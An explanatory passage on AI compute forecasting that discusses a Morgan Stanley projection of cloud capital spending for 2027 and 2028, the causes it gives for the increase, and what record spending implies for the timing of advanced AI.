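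A higher spending forecast can be bad news for AI progress. In July, Morgan Stanley raised its forecasts for five cloud companies' combined capital spending by about a tenth, to $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028. TMTPost's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to a 20% rise in the cost of AI chips and to construction times that had lengthened to three years. Both are reasons to expect computing to cost more and arrive later.

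The same forecast has spending growing by only about 17% in 2028, to another record. Morgan Stanley expects computing capacity to grow from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 120 in 2028, doubling every eighteen months. Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power would grow faster than that. A forecaster who assumed computing power would keep doubling every nine months should still check whether better chips can make up the difference.

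If the current boom is partly a bubble, record spending should lead a forecaster to give more weight to very capable AI arriving in the next two years, and also more weight to a long delay if it doesn't. The chips already on order will speed up research in 2027 and 2028. But the more companies build ahead of their revenue, the more they may have to cut if customers or investors disappoint them, and the effects of those cuts would come mostly after 2028.
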